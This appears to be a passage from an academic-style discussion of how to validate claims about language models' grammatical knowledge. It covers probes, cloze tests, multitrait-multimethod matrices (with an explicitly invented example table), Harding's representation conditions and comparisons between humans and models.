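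A single cue can also affect methods that seem different. Licensors tend to occur with NPIs, which could help a probe detect licensors and could also make "ever" more probable in any sentence that contains a licensor. To separate this association from the grammatical rule, researchers need items such as "Those boys ever wonder whether the doctors went to an art gallery", which has a licensor and an NPI but is ungrammatical.

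Probes and word predictions also start from the same hidden states. In a cloze test, the score of a word w is u(w) · h + b(w), so the model's preference for "are" over "is" is

log [P(are) / P(is)] = (u(are) − u(is)) · h + b(are) − b(is)

The cloze test's score has the same form as a linear probe for number, θ · h + b, but its weights come from the model's training, while the probe's are fitted to the researcher's labels. If the probe uses the same vector that the model uses to predict the verb, the two methods are nearly the same measurement. A probe is more independent of the cloze test if it uses an earlier layer or is trained on a different kind of text, like Wang and colleagues' probe for scrambled sentences.

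Campbell and Fiske (1959), in *Convergent and Discriminant Validation by the Multitrait-Multimethod Matrix*, treat the independence of two measurements as a matter of degree. Agreement between very similar measurements shows that they are reliable, while agreement between very different ones is evidence of validity, meaning that the scores reflect the property they are supposed to measure.

Steps 1 and 4 need qualifications too. A method is only useful if its result depends on what the model knows. BERT's success on the licensor probe adds little evidence, because a classifier that ignores word order does just as well. Two methods can also agree on one question but not on another. For the six models Wang and colleagues studied, the probe and sentence probability both favoured the acceptable sentence in most BLiMP pairs, but they ranked the models in opposite orders.

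### A matrix of traits and methods

The psychologists Campbell and Fiske wanted to know whether tests of personality and intelligence measured what their names suggested. They argued that every score reflects both a trait and the method used to measure it. In one of their examples, from a 1934 study, schoolchildren rated one another. Ratings of courtesy and honesty had a correlation of 0.74, but ratings of courtesy had a correlation of only 0.13 with courtesy scores on a word-association test. The ratings seem to have depended more on a child's general reputation than on courtesy or honesty.

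Campbell and Fiske ask for two kinds of evidence. Convergent validity means different methods of measuring the same trait agree. Discriminant validity means scores for different traits do not agree too closely, even if they come from the same method. Checking both requires at least two traits and two methods.

For language models, the traits could be knowledge of subject-verb agreement and of NPI licensing, and the methods could be sentence probability and a probe. Each model then has four scores, which gives six correlations across a group of models. All the correlations in this table are invented:

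| Scores compared | In common | Common trait | Method effect | General factor |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Agreement by probability, agreement by probe | trait | 0.70 | 0.20 | 0.70 |
| NPIs by probability, NPIs by probe | trait | 0.65 | 0.15 | 0.68 |
| Agreement by probability, NPIs by probability | method | 0.30 | 0.75 | 0.72 |
| Agreement by probe, NPIs by probe | method | 0.35 | 0.80 | 0.74 |
| Agreement by probability, NPIs by probe | neither | 0.20 | 0.15 | 0.66 |
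| NPIs by probability, agreement by probe | neither | 0.25 | 0.10 | 0.67 |

Under Campbell and Fiske's criteria, correlations between different methods' scores for the same trait should be clearly above zero. They should be higher than correlations between scores that share neither trait nor method and, ideally, higher than those between scores that share only a method. The traits should also be related to one another in the same way whichever method is used, but checking this takes at least three traits.

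The "common trait" column meets the criteria that apply. Models that do well on grammatical agreement by one method tend to do well on it by the other, but these scores are a weak predictor of their scores on negative polarity items (NPIs).

In the "method effect" column, a model's probability score for agreement predicts its probability score for NPIs (a correlation of 0.75) but hardly predicts its probe score for agreement. The low correlations between methods make it unlikely that the 0.75 reflects a general knowledge of grammar, though a researcher who had used only sentence probability might have concluded that it did.

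The "general factor" column is the easiest to misread. The two methods agree as closely as in the "common trait" column, but every other pair of measures agrees almost as closely. Some models may know more grammar of every kind, or larger models may do better on any test. Campbell and Fiske discuss a similar case, in which people answered verbal and pictorial questions about mechanical and electrical facts. By one estimate, a general factor accounted for 61% of the systematic variation in scores. That factor could have been workshop experience or familiarity with multiple-choice tests.

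Agarwal and colleagues' non-syntactic control probe was in effect a test of discriminant validity. Even if the structural probe had predicted BLiMP accuracy well, that result would have been hard to interpret without the control probe for comparison.

### Matrices in recent evaluations

Several recent evaluations of language models have applied Campbell and Fiske's approach to personality and mental health, though not to grammar. *Evaluating Persona Consistency in LLM User Simulators Without External Reference Annotations* (2026) studied models that play a user with a given personality. It reported 360 tests, each comparing two methods on one personality facet. The methods agreed significantly in 99% of the tests, but only 68% also met both discriminant criteria. Checking only for agreement would have meant accepting the 31% that showed agreement but failed at least one discriminant criterion.

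*EviDial* (2026), a study of depression predictions, shows one way to control for a general factor. Its matrix has nine symptoms as traits and five protocols as methods. The average correlation was 0.74 for the same symptom across methods and 0.31 for different symptoms within a method. After the researchers subtracted each participant's average, these fell to 0.62 and −0.07, so most of the agreement on individual symptoms did not come from participants' overall level. *EviDial* still warns that the correlations "do not independently confirm construct validity".

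Subtracting each model's average score across phenomena could make the same correction for grammar, but this needs many phenomena. With only two, each model's scores after subtraction are always equal and opposite, so their correlation across models is −1 regardless of the models' linguistic knowledge.

Unreliable scores also lower the correlations in a matrix. If two methods would correlate at 0.8 without random error, but their reliabilities are 0.9 and 0.5, the expected correlation is 0.8 × √(0.9 × 0.5), or about 0.54. *An LLM-Native Psychometric Instrument Reveals a Self-Report--Behavior Gap Across 25 Models* (2026) corrected for this by splitting the ratings of each model's behaviour at random and measuring how well the halves agreed. It reported that models' self-reports did not match their behaviour. Two questionnaires might have agreed perfectly without revealing this mismatch, because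 both would have relied on self-report.

A low correlation can also result from testing models that are too similar. Campbell and Fiske warn that a narrow range of ability lowers correlations, and that this is especially misleading if the range is narrow for some traits and wide for others. This could easily happen with recent language models, which nearly all do well on simple grammatical agreement but differ more on other phenomena.

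### Four combinations of test and probe results

Most studies test too few models to build a matrix. A researcher with one model usually knows whether the model passes a test and whether a probe succeeds. Each of the four possible combinations of results has more than one explanation.

Suppose a model passes a test with items like "The keys to the cabinet ___ on the table", and a probe at the gap detects the subject's grammatical number. The model may use the number to choose the verb, or it may encode the number but choose the verb in some other way, for example from familiar word combinations. An intervention can separate these explanations. If reversing the encoded number at the gap makes the model prefer "is", and an equally large change in a random direction does not, the model probably uses the number. If the reversal has no effect, the model may not use the number, or it may have a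 second copy of it. New items with unfamiliar word combinations would directly test whether the model relies on familiar ones.

If the model passes the test items but the probe fails, the information may be in a form or place that the probe cannot detect, or a shortcut may solve the items without that information. A nonlinear probe, or a probe at other layers and positions, would test the first explanation. A more flexible probe also needs a matched control, such as the same probe on an untrained network. New items on which the shortcut gives the wrong answer would test the second explanation, because a model that relies on the shortcut should fail them.

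In the reverse case, the probe succeeds but the model fails the test. *Linear representations of grammaticality in neural language models* suggests that grammatical information in the hidden states does not always reach the model's output probabilities. But the test may also be unfair, for instance if the wrong sentence conveys a much more common message. The probe may also have relied on a cue in its own training data. Researchers can check the test with closely matched sentence pairs and the probe with a control probe on plain word vectors. If neither check finds a problem, they can strengthen the property in the hidden states. An improvement in the output would suggest that the model can use the information but that the information originally had too little influence.

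When a model fails the test items and the probe fails too, the model may lack the knowledge, or both methods may be unsuitable. The answer key may be wrong, the words may be too rare, or the probe may have had too few examples. Researchers can check this by applying the same items and the same kind of probe to a model that other tests have shown to know the rule. If that model fails as well, the methods are probably unsuitable. If it passes, and people agree with the answer key, the first model's failure is better evidence that it lacks the knowledge.

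Campbell and Fiske also mention that methods may disagree because the trait is not a single thing. "Knowledge of agreement" could be several abilities that usually occur together in people but not in a network. A model might identify subjects well but choose verb forms poorly. A probe for subjects and a test of verb forms could then both be accurate and still give different results.

### Harding's conditions for representation

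Harding asks when a successful probe, together with an intervention, would show that a hidden state represents a property. She proposes three conditions and an experiment for each.

The information condition requires the model's hidden states to carry information about the property. A probe that succeeds on new sentences is enough to show this.

The use condition requires the model to use the information for its task. To test it, the researcher changes the hidden state h to h′ so that the property becomes harder to read but everything else stays the same. The output should then get worse. Harding measures the first part by the entropy of a probe's prediction, which is its uncertainty about the label:

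H(g(h′)) > H(g(h))

This must hold for every successful probe g that plausibly approximates how the later layers read the property. Probes for other properties should give nearly the same predictions as before.

The misrepresentation condition requires that the hidden state can be wrong about the property. Harding's example is "John danced waltzes across the room". BERT might judge this sentence ungrammatical because it represents "waltzes" as a verb. To test this explanation, the researcher changes the hidden state until probes classify "waltzes" as a noun. If the explanation is right, BERT should become more likely to judge the sentence grammatical.

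These conditions are hard to meet in full. Removing everything that a linear probe can use may leave information that a nonlinear probe can find, so an intervention that has no effect does not prove that the model makes no use of the property. An intervention that does have an effect can also be misleading. In "The man with the children ___ at us", a change meant to remove information about whether the nouns are singular or plural might also disrupt the model's analysis of the sentence structure. The model would then lose its preference for "waves" over "wave" even if it had never used the information about number.

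Harding suggests training several probes for each property and checking as many other properties as possible. She also points out that amnesic probing repeats its removal step until a linear probe is completely uncertain, although a smaller change would satisfy the use condition and might do less damage. When two properties are closely correlated, it may be impossible to change one without changing the other. Harding accepts that it can then be indeterminate which of them the hidden state represents.

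*Representation in large language models* rejects the misrepresentation condition, partly because a mostly inaccurate representation can still produce reliable success on a particular task. A model might represent every noun at the start of a sentence as the subject. This would often be wrong in English, but it would cause no errors on a test set in which every sentence begins with its subject. Harding's experiment can still be run on other sentences, but the example shows why the choice of items matters even for claims about hidden states.

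### What remains open even when all methods agree

Agreement between methods cannot by itself show that knowledge is absent. In *Performance vs. competence in human–machine comparisons*, Firestone (2020) gives the example of babies, who drop their toys as if they did not know that things fall. But when babies watch a puppet show, they look longer at an object floating without support than at one resting on a surface. They seem to expect the floating object to fall, and may drop toys only because they have poor control of their hands.

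Repeated failure under fairer conditions is stronger evidence that knowledge is missing. Chimpanzees cannot produce English speech sounds, so researchers taught sign language to a chimpanzee named Nim. He learned some signs and short phrases but never mastered the grammar. Researchers can similarly test a language model by comparing probabilities instead of asking a direct question, then try better-matched pairs and several kinds of probe. If the model fails every time while similar models succeed, it probably lacks the knowledge, though some untried method might still reveal it.

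Agreement between methods also cannot show that a model follows the linguist's rule rather than another procedure with the same results. For example, a model might make the verb agree with the first noun that does not follow a preposition. It would be right on "The keys to the cabinet are on the table" and "Near the keys is a lamp". It would be wrong on "What the boys need is a rest", where the first such noun is "boys" but "is" has to be singular. A researcher who thinks of this procedure can write items to test it, and the result may rule it out, but other procedures will always fit all the items tried so far.

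Campbell and Fiske make the same point about discriminant validity. Researchers can show that a measure of one trait differs from measures of two others, but not that it differs from measures of every other trait. Testing grammar is harder still where linguists disagree about the rule, as they do for NPIs, because it is unclear which rule a model would have to follow.

High scores by every method do not show that a model knows language as people do. Firestone, who writes mainly about image recognition, points out that people and machines can perform equally well for different reasons, or perform differently despite similar knowledge. He recommends giving machines human limitations, giving people the limitations of machines, and adapting the task to each where necessary. Hu and colleagues applied a similar idea when they gave language models instructions more like those the human participants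 had received.

The human standard has to be realistic too. *The Comparative Psychology of Artificial Intelligence* warns against "anthropofabulation", the habit of comparing machines with an inflated idea of what people can do. For example, a model that gets 10% of BLiMP pairs wrong is still no worse than a typical person.

A more informative comparison asks whether people and models make errors on the same items. If each gets 80% right and their errors are unrelated, both will be right on 64% of items and both wrong on 4%, so they will agree on 68%. If they actually agree on 84%, the agreement beyond chance is

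κ = (0.84 − 0.68) / (1 − 0.68) = 0.5

where 1 would mean that they make errors on exactly the same items. The natural standard for the model is the same figure calculated for two people. But even a model that matched it might produce the errors in a different way. BERT and people both make more agreement errors in nonsense sentences, for example, and this does not show that the cause is the same.

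### Is behaviour on good tests enough?

Some researchers doubt that probes are needed. Agarwal and colleagues conclude that targeted tests of a model's output "remain the gold standard" for syntactic knowledge. There is a good case for this view, because knowing a rule of grammar should affect how a model handles new sentences, and a well-built test measures this directly. Linguists have learned most of what they know about human grammar from people's judgments, without looking inside the brain. Probes also add sources of error, such as the choice of layer and training sentences.

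By contrast, Li and Kim conclude that researchers who rely only on output probabilities may underestimate what models represent, because on some constructions the probe did better in nearly all their models.

If the question is only whether a model's output follows a linguistic rule, good behavioural tests are enough, and a probe could at most suggest further test items. Such tests cannot by themselves establish what the model encodes or uses, because different mechanisms can produce the same answers on any finite set of items. Knowing the mechanism can matter in practice because it helps predict errors on untested sentences.
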